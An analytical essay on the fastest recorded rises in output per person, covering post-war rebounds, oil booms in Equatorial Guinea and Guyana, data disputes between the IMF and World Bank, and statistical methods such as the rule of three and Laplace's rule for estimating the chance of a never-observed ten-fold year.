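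Other lists rank countries by growth in total output, which partly reflects population growth. The World Factbook's *Rank Order*, a CIA list with figures mostly for 2004, shows 14 economies growing by 10 percent or more, four of them by 20 percent or more and one, Iraq, by more than 50 percent. A similar list for 2012, *Economy > GDP > Real growth rate*, puts Libya at 104.5 percent and the next country, Sierra Leone, at 15.2 percent. Libya's total output may therefore have doubled that year, although its output per person did not.

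Early estimates like these can be badly wrong. The Factbook put Liberia's growth in 2004 at 21.8 percent, but the World Bank's current series shows output per person rising by only 1.4 percent that year. Population growth can explain only a small part of that gap.

Years of fast growth are common if the threshold is lower, at least in poor countries. UNCTAD's *Development and Globalization* (2016) looked at 41 of the "least developed countries", the UN's category for the poorest states. Between 1991 and 2015, 37 of them had at least one year in which total output grew by 7 percent or more, and 13 kept this up for five years or longer.

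The ten World Bank series behind the table of record years contain 530 yearly changes in output per person. They break down as follows:

| Rise in output per person | Country-years |
|---|---|
| Over 10% | 81 |
| Over 20% | 37 |
| Over 50% | 11 |
| Over 100% | 1 |
| 900% or more | 0 |

These are ten of the most unstable economies in the world, so the shares would be far too high for a typical country. The counts of 11 and 1 are minimums for the whole world, and including Guyana in 2022 would almost certainly raise the first to 12.

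The last row of the table excludes an error in the Omani series. In the December 2024 copy, output per person is 0.0028 dollars in 1964 and 2,726 dollars in 1965, a rise of nearly a million-fold. Someone evidently forgot to convert the units of the earlier years. Multiplying the early constant-price figures by a million turns the jump into a fall of 1.7 percent, and at current prices, FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Oman* shows 108 dollars in both years. A program that searched this file for ten-fold years would have found only this error.

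### Rebounds

Recovery from a collapse accounts for about half of the record years. The size of the collapse limits how far output can bounce back. If a country loses a share *L* of its output and then regains all of it in one year, output multiplies by

1 / (1 − *L*)

A loss of half allows a doubling. A ten-fold rebound needs a loss of 90 percent.

| Rebound | Loss since the earlier year | Full recovery would multiply output by | Actual factor |
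|---|---|---|---|
| Libya 2012 | 49% since 2010 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Macao 2023 | 55% since 2019 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Rwanda 1995 | 42% since 1993 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Iraq 2004 | 39% since 2002 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Lebanon 1991 | 30% since 1988 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Kuwait 1992 | 29% since 1989 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Liberia 1997 | 93% since 1972 | 13.5 | 1.9 |

Most of these countries recovered nearly everything they had lost or slightly more, but by 1995 Kuwait's output per person was 60 percent above its 1989 level. This was probably in part because hundreds of thousands of foreign workers left during and after the Gulf War, so the oil that Kuwait pumped in the 1990s was shared among fewer people.

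Liberia is the only country in the table where output per person had fallen far enough for a ten-fold rebound, but no such rebound happened. Output per person fell from 3,181 dollars in 1972 to 216 in 1995. Its largest rise in a single year, by far, was 91 percent, in 1997. It reached 763 dollars in 2002, about three and a half times the low, and then a second civil war cut it by 31 percent in 2003. In 2024 it was still only about a fifth of its 1972 level.

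Libya kept more of its capacity to produce than Liberia did. The fighting of 2011 stopped most of Libya's oil production, but the wells, pipelines and ports were largely intact, and crews could reopen them within months. Macao's casinos and hotels stood half empty during the pandemic and needed only visitors to recover. Liberia had declined for more than two decades, during which mines closed and many skilled people fled or died. Even at peace, it could not restore its mines and skilled workforce in a year.

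A ten-fold rebound would therefore need a country to lose nine-tenths of its output while keeping nearly everything needed to produce it. A blockade or a total shutdown might do this briefly. But even in Macao, which depends on tourism, output per person fell by only 55 percent in 2020, when the pandemic almost stopped tourism there. The steepest one-year fall in the ten series is Iraq's 64 percent in 1991, which is measured from the doubtful figure for 1990. A full recovery from that fall would be a 2.8-fold rise.

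### New oil

New oil can push output beyond any earlier level. Werker explains that it affects the figures so strongly because every barrel adds its market value to GDP as soon as someone extracts it, even if foreigners own the field and most people's lives stay the same. Resources drove or enabled 17 of his 33 long episodes.

He adds that a trebling of oil prices can have the same mechanical effect. That is true of output at current prices, but output at constant prices depends on the number of barrels, so a country has to pump a lot more oil to produce a record year in that series. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, yet Kuwait's real output per person fell by 18 percent in 1974.

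If an economy produces 100 units and everything else stays the same, a new industry has to add 900 units within a year to raise output per person ten-fold, which makes it nine times as large as the whole existing economy. If the population also grows by 4 percent, as Equatorial Guinea's did in 1997, the new industry has to be 9.4 times as large. On the World Bank's figures, all the output that Equatorial Guinea added that year was 1.5 times its previous total.

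The next most dramatic case is Oman, where output per person nearly tripled between 1966 and 1968, after oil exports began. The rises in those two years were 62 and 77 percent at constant prices and 54 and 72 percent at current prices, so the jump does not depend on how statisticians adjusted for inflation. Libya's oil boom was slower but lasted longer, with output per person rising by between 25 and 40 percent each year from 1962 to 1965.

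Oil production takes time to build up, even in a very small country. According to the IMF, Equatorial Guinea produced 16,900 barrels a day in 1996 and 56,600 in 1997. IMF (2001) put production at 117,900 barrels a day in 2000 and projected 212,600 for 2001. The oil industry alone therefore needed about five years to grow ten-fold, and the rest of the economy grew much more slowly.

Market reforms don't appear among the causes of the record years, although Werker credits them with driving or enabling 13 of the 33 long episodes. China is on his list for 33 years in a row and Singapore for 13, but neither has a year in the table. Reform seems to raise growth by several percentage points over a long period, because firms and workers need time to learn new trades and build new factories. An oil well or a reopened port can change a small country's output in months.

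### Equatorial Guinea in 1997

The record itself is uncertain, because different institutions give very different figures for the same year.

| Source | Growth of total output in 1997 | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, 1999 and 2001 | 71.2% | about 65% |
| Bank of Central African States | 95.3% | about 88% |
| World Bank | 150.0% | 140.5% |

The IMF published the lowest and oldest figure in August 1999, citing the country's authorities and its own staff's estimates, and repeated it unchanged in October 2001. The middle figure comes from *Equatorial Guinea GDP Annual Growth Rate*, a page on the data aggregator Trading Economics, which credits it to the regional central bank. The highest is the World Bank's, which StatisticsTimes and FRED reproduce. The per-person figures in the first two rows are calculated assuming population growth of about 4 percent, the rate implied by the World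 Bank's series.

If the 65 percent figure for growth per person is right, Equatorial Guinea would drop from first place to fifth, behind Libya, Liberia, Oman and Macao, and no country in the table would have doubled its output per person in a year.

Part of the disagreement is probably about how much weight to give oil. The IMF reported that oil production rose 3.35-fold in 1997 and that the rest of the economy grew by 19.4 percent. If oil made up a share *s* of output in 1996, total output should have multiplied by

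3.35*s* + 1.194(1 − *s*)

The IMF's 71 percent then implies that oil was 24 percent of output in 1996. The central bank's figure implies 35 percent, and the World Bank's implies 61 percent. The shares can differ this much because constant-price accounts value each barrel at the prices of a base year. If oil was expensive compared with timber and cocoa in that year, the oil industry looks larger, and the whole economy appears to grow faster when oil production rises sharply.

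This can't be the full explanation, though. Oil production rose by another 46 percent in 1998, while the rest of the economy hardly grew. The same calculation gives 22 percent growth for 1998 with the IMF's oil share, exactly what the IMF reported. With the World Bank's share it gives 38 percent, but the World Bank reported 24 percent. Either the Bank used different estimates of oil production or of the non-oil economy in at least one of the two years, or its figure for 1997 is too high.

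I would trust the IMF's figure somewhat more, because its parts fit together for both years.

That is weak support for the number, because the IMF's own directors were worried about the country's statistics and called for better data in both 1999 and 2001.

None of this could make 1997 a ten-fold year. Even if oil had been the entire economy in 1996, output would have grown only as fast as oil production, by a factor of 3.35. Equatorial Guinea added about 40,000 barrels a day of production in 1997, but ten-fold growth in output would have required between 250,000 and 630,000, depending on oil's weight in the economy.

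### Ireland in 2015

In July 2016 Ireland's statistics office reported that the economy had grown by 26.3 percent in the previous year. Irish jobs, wages and factories had seen no similar growth. Multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries, so the income from this property counted as Irish output, including income from goods that contractors made in other countries.

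The jump shows up in GDP mainly because of where companies chose to hold their assets. It was neither an error nor a change of method like Nigeria's rebasing, as the statisticians had followed the international rules correctly. The office later introduced "modified gross national income", which strips out many of the effects of such company decisions, to give a better idea of how the country was doing.

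Ireland's jump was well short of the record years, but a similar jump in a very small country has no obvious upper limit. Companies can transfer a patent in an afternoon, much faster than they can drill an oil or gas well. A microstate with an annual output of 100 million dollars would need an extra 900 million a year for a ten-fold rise, much less than the profits of a single large technology company. Such transfers are probably the easiest way for a ten-fold year to appear in the national accounts without a data error, though the rise would have little to do with how much the people there produce.

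### The distance to ten-fold

Equatorial Guinea's 140 percent rise in 1997 is less than a sixth of the 900 percent that a ten-fold year requires. An economy that kept growing at Equatorial Guinea's rate would take about two years and seven months to multiply its output per person by ten. Even if the three largest rises in the table, Equatorial Guinea's oil boom and the recoveries of Libya and Liberia, had all happened to one country in the same year, its output per person would have multiplied by only 8.8.

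## Ten-fold growth over several years or decades

The shortest ten-fold rise found so far took seven years. Output per person in Equatorial Guinea rose from 546 dollars in 1994 to 5,883 in 2001, a 10.8-fold increase. South Korea and China, the usual examples of rapid growth, took about 30 years, and Britain and the United States took more than a century.

The first five rows of the table use the World Bank's constant-price figures. These are the Equatorial Guinea series and FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Guyana*, *Constant GDP per capita for China*, *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea* and *Constant GDP per capita for Botswana*. The other rows are approximate and follow the Maddison estimates, where the result depends on the edition and the starting year.

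| Country | Shortest ten-fold window | Example | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | 7 years | 1994–2001 | 40% |
| Guyana | 25 years | 2000–2025 | 10% |
| China | 27 years | 1980–2007 | 9% |
| South Korea | 30 years | 1962–1992 | 8% |
| Botswana | 30 years | 1960–1990 | 8% |
| Taiwan | about 35 years | from the early 1960s | 7% |
| Japan | about 40 years | from 1950 | 6% |
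| United States | 120–140 years | from the mid-nineteenth century | just under 2% |
| Britain | 160–180 years | from the early or mid-nineteenth century | about 1.4% |

Nobody seems to have searched every country for its shortest period of ten-fold growth, so a faster case may exist, most likely in the Persian Gulf before 1950. Kuwait had very few people when it began exporting oil in 1946. By 1950, when Maddison's figures for it start, its output per person was already among the highest in the world. Output per person there could easily have risen ten-fold in under seven years without the rise appearing in the annual data.

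### Equatorial Guinea from 1991 to 2008

Equatorial Guinea's output per person was falling before the oil came, and reached a low of 349 dollars in 1991. It then rose every year until 2008, to 13,048 dollars. That is a 37-fold increase in 17 years, or an average of 24 percent a year.

The growth was very uneven. In the seven years from 1994 to 2001, output per person grew 5.9-fold over three years (1996, 1997 and 2001) and only 1.8-fold over the other four. The length of the window therefore depends heavily on a few figures, above all the disputed one for 1997. Using the IMF's estimate of about 65 percent for that year instead of the World Bank's 140 percent lengthens the shortest ten-fold window from seven years to nine. The two institutions also disagree about 2001, when total output grew by 37.5 percent according to the IMF (2003), but output *per person* grew by 53 percent according to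 the World Bank. Also using the IMF's growth rates for 2000–2002, and assuming that the population grew by 4 percent a year, lengthens the window to ten years. The estimate probably can't be narrowed beyond seven to ten years.

In current dollars, the rise is more than twice as large. FRED's current-price series rises 81-fold, from 225 dollars in 1991 to 18,211 in 2008. The difference comes from prices and exchange rates, above all the price of oil, which was roughly five times as high in 2008 as in 1991. Between 2003 and 2005, output per person nearly tripled in current dollars, mostly because oil sold for more, but it rose by 44 percent at constant prices.

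The country's output per person then fell by 61 percent between 2008 and 2024, to 5,042 dollars. This is still 14 times the 1991 level, but it is below the 2001 level, when the ten-fold window ended.

### Guyana since 2019

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, began producing oil in December 2019. Output per person had grown slowly before that, rising by two-thirds between 2000 and 2019. It then rose roughly six-fold in six years.

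| Year | Output per person (2015 dollars) | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,279 | 3% |
| 2020 | 9,011 | 44% |
| 2021 | 10,712 | 19% |
| 2022 | 17,365 | 62% |
| 2023 | 23,101 | 33% |
| 2024 | 33,035 | 43% |
| 2025 | about 37,900 | 15% |

The 2025 figure is calculated from total output growth of 15.4 percent, given in the World Bank's April 2026 country note *Guyana*, and population growth of 0.6 percent. The Rio Times' *Guyana's Race to Build an Economy That Outlasts Oil* puts output growth that year at 19.3 percent, which would make the six-year rise 6.2-fold instead of 6.0-fold.

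The IMF (2025) reports that Guyana's total output grew by an average of 47 percent a year in 2022–2024, the fastest rate in the world. At that rate, an economy grows ten-fold in six years. Guyana grew that fast for three years, which roughly tripled its output per person.

At purchasing power parity (PPP), Guyana's output per person went from about 13,000 international dollars in 2019 to more than 80,000, again a six-fold rise. On this measure Guyana has overtaken the United States. At market exchange rates it is still far behind, with output per person of 31,604 current dollars in 2025, according to the World Bank. PPP conversion raises the figure so much because many things are cheap in Guyana, but a barrel of oil sells for about the same price wherever it comes from. The PPP figure therefore probably overstates Guyana's output per person, since the country's main product is oil.

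Guyana's growth rate, like Equatorial Guinea's, depends on how statisticians weight oil. In 2024 Guyana's oil sector grew by 57.7 percent and the rest of the economy by 13.1 percent, according to the IMF. Total growth of 43.6 percent implies that oil made up 68 percent of the economy in the constant-price accounts for 2023. At 2023 prices, oil's share that year was 57 percent. With that weight, the economy would have grown by about 38 percent in 2024, which is much lower but still remarkable for a single year.

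Estimates of Guyana's population also differ. The IMF's country page, *Guyana and the IMF*, gives 1.024 million, while the World Bank gives 0.8 million. If the higher number is right, output per person is about a fifth lower than the usual figures. The growth factor would not change if the population had always been larger by the same proportion. But if the extra people arrived after 2019, the six-fold rise would be slightly less than five-fold.

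Guyana's shortest ten-fold window is currently 25 years, from 2000 to 2025. The World Bank forecasts growth of 16.3, 23.5 and 21.2 percent for 2026, 2027 and 2028, as two more production vessels start work. If that happens and the population keeps growing slowly, output per person in 2028 will be 10.3 times its 2019 level, which would shorten the window to nine years. Guyana would also have started from a much higher level of output per person than Equatorial Guinea did. The forecasts could easily be too high or too low. In May 2025 the IMF forecast growth of 10.3 percent for that year, about two-thirds of the World Bank's later estimate.

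### Whether Guyana's rise is the fastest on record

Aris (2026), in *Guyana's oil boom has lifted it past the US*, calls the country's growth "the fastest transformation of a national income figure anyone has recorded". The article reports on Our World in Data's *Guyana’s oil-driven economy has seen the world’s fastest growth*, which claims only that Guyana has had the fastest growth in output per person over the past decade, not the fastest ever recorded.

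The claim does not hold in the World Bank's data, which Our World in Data also uses for its chart. The table shows the largest factor by which output per person multiplied over five years and over six years.

| | Best five years | Best six years |
|---|---|---|
| Guyana | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Equatorial Guinea, World Bank figures | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Equatorial Guinea, with the IMF's figure for 1997 | 4.3 | 6.5 |

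Equatorial Guinea is clearly ahead on the World Bank's figures, but if the IMF is right about 1997, Guyana had the better five years. Using the IMF's growth for 2000 and 2001 as well lowers Equatorial Guinea's best six years to 5.7, and Guyana would then lead on both measures. The IMF's figure for 1997 is somewhat more credible than the World Bank's, so the claim might be true for these two countries, though it would still leave out the early Gulf oil states. In dollars added per person, Guyana is well ahead of Equatorial Guinea on any of these figures.

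According to the same article's subheading, "output grew 860%" between 2020 and 2025. This refers to oil production, which multiplied by 9.6, and not to the whole economy. Even the industry behind the boom therefore took more than five years to grow ten-fold, counting from its first full year.

### Ten-fold rises without a record year

China and South Korea each multiplied their output per person by ten without any year close to those in the table of record rises. Between 1980 and 2007, China's fastest growth was just under 14 percent, in 1984. Between 1962 and 1992, South Korea's was 13 percent, in 1973. Output per person rose in China in all 27 years, and in South Korea it fell only in 1980, by 3 percent. This fits Broadberry and Wallis's finding that rich countries pulled ahead mainly because their economies shrank less often.

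The Maddison Project estimates slower growth for China, which would make its window longer. Some of the growth in Japan's window was recovery, since its output per person in 1950 was still below its level at the start of the 1940s.

Botswana had a bigger burst of growth early on. Diamond mining helped raise its output per person by 24 percent in 1971 and 22 percent in 1972, and output per person kept growing quickly until 1990. Since then it has grown by only 1.6 percent a year, for a total of 72 percent by 2024. At its earlier pace, Botswana would have completed a second ten-fold rise by about 2020.

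Britain and the United States took so much longer partly because they were among the first to industrialise. Their firms had to wait for someone to invent the steam turbine or the assembly line. South Korean firms could buy machines and copy methods that already existed, so they could make up several decades of progress in one. This advantage shrinks as a country catches up, which is one reason no already rich country has multiplied its output by ten in 30 years.

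### How often fast growth lasts for eight or ten years

Economists who study growth episodes usually look for periods of eight or ten years. These are much too short for a ten-fold rise at ordinary growth rates, but they give some idea of how often countries achieve even part of one.

Werker lists 33 episodes of double-digit growth in total output. He joined overlapping eight-year periods into one episode, so an episode can be much longer than eight years. The median episode lasted ten years, long enough at 10 percent a year to multiply total output by about 2.6. A ten-fold rise at that rate takes 24 years, and only the episodes in China (33 years), Botswana (28) and Oman (26) lasted that long. Equatorial Guinea's lasted 21 years, but its output grew by more than 20 percent a year, so it also rose more than ten-fold. Five episodes, including those in China and Equatorial Guinea, were still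 going when the data ended in 2010, so they may have lasted longer than the list shows.

Natural resources were behind about half of the episodes, and recovery from conflict contributed to nine. Foreign aid or money sent home by migrants also contributed to nine, and government spending on infrastructure or people to five. Many episodes had more than one cause. Sierra Leone, for example, was recovering from a civil war, received aid and exported diamonds.

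Werker compared these episodes with 148 others in which growth averaged 6 to 7 percent over eight years. Income from natural resources was worth 24 percent of output in the faster group and 7.5 percent in the slower one. The faster countries also had weaker legal rights, higher business taxes and more bribery on average. This doesn't show that bad government causes growth, because a country with a big enough oil field can grow very quickly however badly it is run. South Korea isn't among the 33, although it multiplied its output per person by ten in 30 years.

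Jones and Olken (2007), in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, identified the best and worst ten years of growth for each of the 125 countries with at least 20 years of data. They used output per person, which removes the effect of population growth. In half of the countries, output per person ended the best decade at least 50 percent above its previous peak, and in several it doubled or more. Only 6 percent of countries ended their best decade no higher than an earlier peak.

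Rebounds therefore account for few of the best decades, but about half of the record single years. A war-damaged economy can recover in a year or two, after which it must grow by other means. Jones and Olken acknowledge that their data for many poor countries start in 1960, so they may have missed some recoveries from earlier slumps, but they found a similar pattern among booms later in each country's data.

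Their most surprising result is that 90 percent of the countries grew faster than the United States over some ten-year period, including 92 percent of the poorest third. But 94 percent grew more slowly than the United States over another ten-year period. Among countries that started below the median income, only 24 percent grew faster than the United States over the whole period since 1960. Most poor countries have therefore caught up for a decade at some point but not sustained it.

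Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik reached a similar view of how growth starts in *Growth Accelerations* (2005). They counted an episode when growth in output per person rose by at least 2 percentage points, to at least 3.5 percent a year, and stayed there for eight years. Output also had to end above its earlier peak, which excluded episodes that were only recoveries from a slump. They found more than 80 accelerations since the 1950s. Most had no obvious trigger, and most economic reforms did not set one off. The 3.5 percent threshold is low compared with the growth rates in the table of ten-fold windows, because output per person growing at that rate takes 67 years to increase ten-fold.

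### Why a high rate is hard to sustain

Growth that comes from a single industry slows partly because each year's addition has to be larger than the last just to keep the rate the same. A second production vessel doubles a country's oil output, but a fifth adds only a quarter. Guyana produced 142 million barrels of oil in 2023 and 225 million in 2024, an increase of 58 percent. To grow by 58 percent again in 2025, it would have had to add about 131 million barrels. It added 36 million, and growth in the oil sector fell to 16 percent.

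Oil fields also yield less as their oil runs out, whereas a factory can go on producing as long as its owner maintains it. An oil exporter must therefore find new fields to keep its output from falling, and Equatorial Guinea did not find enough to replace its old ones.

The reforms that start growth in other countries often have a one-time effect too. Jones and Olken used a statistical test to find when countries' average growth rates clearly changed, and found 30 upward breaks and 43 downward ones. At the upward breaks, growth rose by an average of 6.8 percentage points, but faster accumulation of machines and buildings explained only 7 percent of the increase. Trade as a share of output rose by about a quarter. This suggests that countries first grew by making better use of what they had, for instance by moving workers from farms into export factories, a move each worker can make only once.

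Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik put more weight on investment, which also rose in the accelerations they studied. Jones and Olken reply that the two sets of data are similar and that the rise in investment is too small to explain much. They seem right about the start of a boom, but that doesn't show that a country can keep growing for 30 years without investing heavily.

The downward breaks had different causes. Inflation rose in 33 of the 39 cases with data, investment fell, and armed conflict became more common. Sustaining growth therefore requires a government to avoid several kinds of trouble for decades, though one good policy change may be enough to start it. The test misses most small changes, so these 73 breaks are mainly large ones.

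A country's best decade usually reflects good luck, such as high export prices, as well as sound policies, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. Growth after an exceptional decade therefore tends to be closer to average, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, argued in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014) that this is one of the most reliable facts about growth. They warned against assuming that China and India would keep growing as fast as they had.

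*Trillions Gained and Lost* (Pritchett, Sen and colleagues, 2013) measured how strong the effect is by dividing the histories of 125 countries into episodes of at least eight years and using growth in one episode to predict growth in the next. For countries that had been growing faster than average, each additional percentage point of past growth predicted only about 0.39 points of additional growth in the next ten years. For countries that had been growing slowly, it predicted 0.12 points.

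A rough calculation shows how this affects a ten-fold rise. Suppose a country's output per person grows by 10 percent a year for a decade while the world average is 2 percent. Its 8-point lead would be expected to shrink to about 3.1 points in the next decade, giving growth of 5.1 percent a year, and growth would be expected to slow to 3.2 percent in the decade after that. Along this path, output per person would take about 54 years to rise ten-fold, compared with 24 years at a constant 10 percent. The calculation assumes that the country follows the average pattern, and China and South Korea did far better. But it is a better guide to the typical fast-growing country than extending its best decade into the future.

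Brazil shows that fast growth can stop. Its output per person grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, and then not at all from 1980 to 2002. Given Brazil's record and its level of income, Pritchett and colleagues would have predicted growth of about 4 percent a year after 1980. At that rate, output per person would have been 16,653 dollars in 2002, but it was 6,885 dollars.

### Who receives the income

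Oil that a foreign company pumps counts towards a country's GDP even if the profit goes abroad. Gross national income subtracts the profits that go to foreigners and adds what residents earn abroad, so it can be far lower than GDP in an oil boom led by foreign companies.

Equatorial Guinea's government received a fairly small part of the oil money. The IMF's figures for 2002 imply that the government's oil revenue equalled about 22% of the country's exports, which were mostly oil. Much of the rest went to the oil companies, to cover their costs and as profit.

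The boom was also largely confined to oil. Total output grew by 37.5 percent in 2001, but output outside the oil sector grew by 3.6 percent, about as fast as the population. For people who neither worked in oil nor received money from it, 2001 was probably an ordinary year, even though it completed the fastest ten-fold rise in the data. By 2008 oil and gas made up 77 percent of GDP, according to the OECD's *African Economic Outlook 2010* (2010).

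Even the government's share did little for most people. CounterPunch's *From Cocoa Fields to Oil Fields in Equatorial Guinea* (2003) quotes a US Department of Energy assessment, which found strong evidence that officials had misappropriated oil revenue for "lavish personal expenditures". The department noted that real output per person had doubled in five years with "little positive change in social indicators". The IMF wrote that year, in milder terms, of "uneven progress" on human development.

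Guyana's growth looks broader. Its non-oil economy grew by 14.3 percent in 2025, far faster than its population, with gains in farming, manufacturing and construction. This growth still depends on oil revenue, which pays for much of the public investment behind it. The government has also given cash grants to every adult, abolished tuition fees at public universities and spent more on health.

Much of the oil income still leaves Guyana. The World Bank reports a net outflow of foreign direct investment equal to 14.2 percent of GDP in 2024, and expects further outflows as oil companies take their proceeds home. Nobody knows how much the boom has reduced poverty, because Guyana has published no official poverty estimates since oil production began and the World Bank has no figures for any year after 2000.

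## What can be inferred when an event has never been recorded

No ten-fold year appears on record, which limits how common such years can be but does not make them impossible. If every country-year since 1950 were a separate test, ten-fold years could not plausibly make up more than about 0.02 percent of them. But they are not separate tests, and the limit applies only to years broadly like those on record.

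### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem after performing an operation many times without a disaster. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula they credit to Hanley. If an event has not happened in *N* cases, where *N* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is 3/*N*. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can be fairly confident that the true death rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero.

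The 3 comes from a short calculation. If an event has probability *p* each time, the chance of *N* cases without it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

For large *N* the solution is very close to −ln 0.05 / *N*, or 2.996/*N*.

The Maddison database has close to 2,800 pre-industrial estimates of output per person, according to Our World in Data, so the upper limit for ten-fold years before industrialisation is 3/2,800, or 0.11 percent (about one year in 930). The Penn World Table of Feenstra and colleagues has at most 13,505 yearly changes (73 for each of 185 countries), so its limit is 0.022 percent, or one year in 4,500. Both limits are a little too low because both counts overstate the number of yearly changes. The 2,800 estimates are levels, and a series always has fewer yearly changes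 than levels. The Penn World Table has gaps.

The pre-industrial limit is almost five times the modern one only because the modern sample is larger. Both samples contain zero events, so the difference is not evidence that ten-fold years were more likely in the Middle Ages. If historians added another 10,700 uneventful years to the medieval series, the two limits would be the same, though nothing about medieval economies would have changed. A better reason to think the two eras differed is that pre-industrial incomes had little room to rise.

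An upper limit is also a poor forecast. A rate of 0.022 percent a year would give 185 countries about four ten-fold years per century, but being unable to rule out that rate is no reason to expect it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's overestimates of risk compound when people combine probabilities. Suppose an analyst lists ten possible causes of a ten-fold year, none of which has ever produced one, and applies the rule to each. The ten limits add up to 30/*N*, but the record contains no ten-fold year from any cause, so the limit for all of them together is still 3/*N*.

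### Laplace's rule of succession

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for a single estimate instead of a limit. If an event has happened *s* times in *N* trials, the probability that it happens in the next one is

(*s* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

If none of *N* observations contains an event, the estimated probability of an event in the next observation is 1/(*N* + 2). This formula assumes that, before seeing any data, we consider every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. It gives 0.036 percent for the pre-industrial sample and 0.0074 percent for the modern one, about a third of the upper limits.

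These small probabilities add up over many countries. Under the same assumptions, after *N* trials without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*N* + *m* + 1). For 185 countries, this gives a 1.4 percent chance of at least one ten-fold year next year, and a 58 percent chance over the next century. Laplace's rule always gives even odds that an event that has not happened in *N* trials will happen at least once in the next *N* + 1.

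A 58 percent chance is surely too high for an economy with no special reason to grow explosively. The rule's starting assumption inflates the estimate. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule gives the event a 50 percent chance on the first trial. Anyone who knew anything about farms or factories would have given ten-fold growth a lower chance in the first year they looked at.

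In a more general version, the user chooses the probability of success on the first trial, *f*. After *N* failures, the estimate for the next trial is 1/(*N* + 1/*f*). Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains how researchers have used this version to forecast artificial general intelligence, treating each calendar year without success as a failed trial.

| First-trial probability | After 2,800 uneventful years | After 13,505 uneventful years |
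|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 2,802 | 1 in 13,507 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,800 | 1 in 23,505 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,002,800 | 1 in 1,013,505 |

Someone who initially puts the chance of ten-fold growth in a given year at one in a million learns almost nothing from the modern record, because they already expected to see none in 13,505 years. The record only changes the minds of people who thought ten-fold years were fairly common.

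No neutral starting assumption avoids this choice. Jeffreys's prior, a popular alternative to Laplace's assumption, halves the modern estimate to 0.0037 percent, and Haldane's prior reduces it to zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the same criticism of supposedly uninformative assumptions and recommends using what is actually known about the event. It adds that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because deliberately cautious numbers can backfire in later calculations.

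The rule can also give different answers for different units of time. After one uneventful year, it gives a one-in-three chance of an event in the next year. If the same year is counted as twelve uneventful months, the chance rises to 48 percent. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction. The difference is negligible with 73 years of data, but it matters for anything that has existed for only a year or two.

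### Countries and years are not independent

The textbook *Statistics for Business* notes that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. National economies satisfy neither condition. Wars, pandemics and oil prices affect many countries at once. A country that had no oil in 1700 also had none in 1701, so a hundred annual figures for it mostly repeat the same information.

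Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent trials a sample is worth. If each year has observations for *m* countries, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two countries in the same year, the effective number of trials is

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The correlations in the next table are made up, because nobody can measure how ten-fold years cluster when there are none.

| Correlation between countries | Effective trials | Upper limit per year |
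|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,505 | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 4,755 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 696 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 73 | 4% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between countries nearly triples the limit. If all 185 countries were perfectly correlated, they would provide no more evidence than one.

The pre-industrial sample may be smaller still. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre counts 13 countries with new estimates for centuries before the Industrial Revolution. If each country had about four distinct eras, and extra years within an era added no information, there would be only about 50 independent trials. The upper limit would then be about 6 percent, and Laplace's rule would give 1.9 percent.

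Counting the record as only fifty independent observations is probably too pessimistic for single-year jumps. The resulting limit of 6 percent would allow a ten-fold year every 17 years on average, and even two such years would have made a country a hundred times richer. The surviving records would show growth that large. But the limit of 0.11 percent is too low, because it treats 2,800 figures from a small number of countries as independent of each other.

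Dependence between countries matters less if the question is whether *any* country will have a ten-fold year. If each year counts as one trial for the whole world, there have been 73 trials without such a year, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/75, or 1.3 percent, for next year. Counting every country separately gives almost the same chance, 1.4 percent.

The probability also varies with the size of the economy. *Scaling the volatility of GDP growth rates* (Canning, Amaral and colleagues, 1998) found that growth varies more in small economies than in large ones. By its two estimates, the swings are 2.2 or 2.8 times as large in an economy a thousandth the size of another. An upper limit on the probability for the average country is therefore too high for the United States and too low for a small economy like Equatorial Guinea.

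### How quickly large jumps become rare

Counting only ten-fold years discards most of the data, because it treats a year of 2 percent growth and a year of 140 percent growth alike. Smaller jumps can help us estimate the chance of a ten-fold year if we know how quickly jumps become rarer as they get larger, which statisticians call the shape of the distribution's tail.

With an exponential tail, as in the standard example of the Laplace distribution, each equal step up in growth cuts the probability by the same factor. With a power law, the probability falls by the same factor each time the size of the jump doubles, so very large jumps are much less rare. Researchers usually measure growth in logarithms, in which a 50 percent rise is 0.41, a doubling is 0.69 and a ten-fold rise is 2.30.

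The figures in the next table are illustrative. The table assumes that output per person rises by 50 percent or more in one country-year in 1,000, which roughly matches the dozen or so cases in the World Bank's data. Each row then extends the tail of the distribution in a different way. The exponential row uses a standard deviation of 0.10, which suits a volatile economy.

| Assumed tail beyond a 50% rise | Chance of a ten-fold year | Doublings expected in 13,505 country-years | Ten-fold years expected |
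|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 450 trillion | 0.2 | practically 0 |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 1 in 183,000 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 1 in 32,000 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
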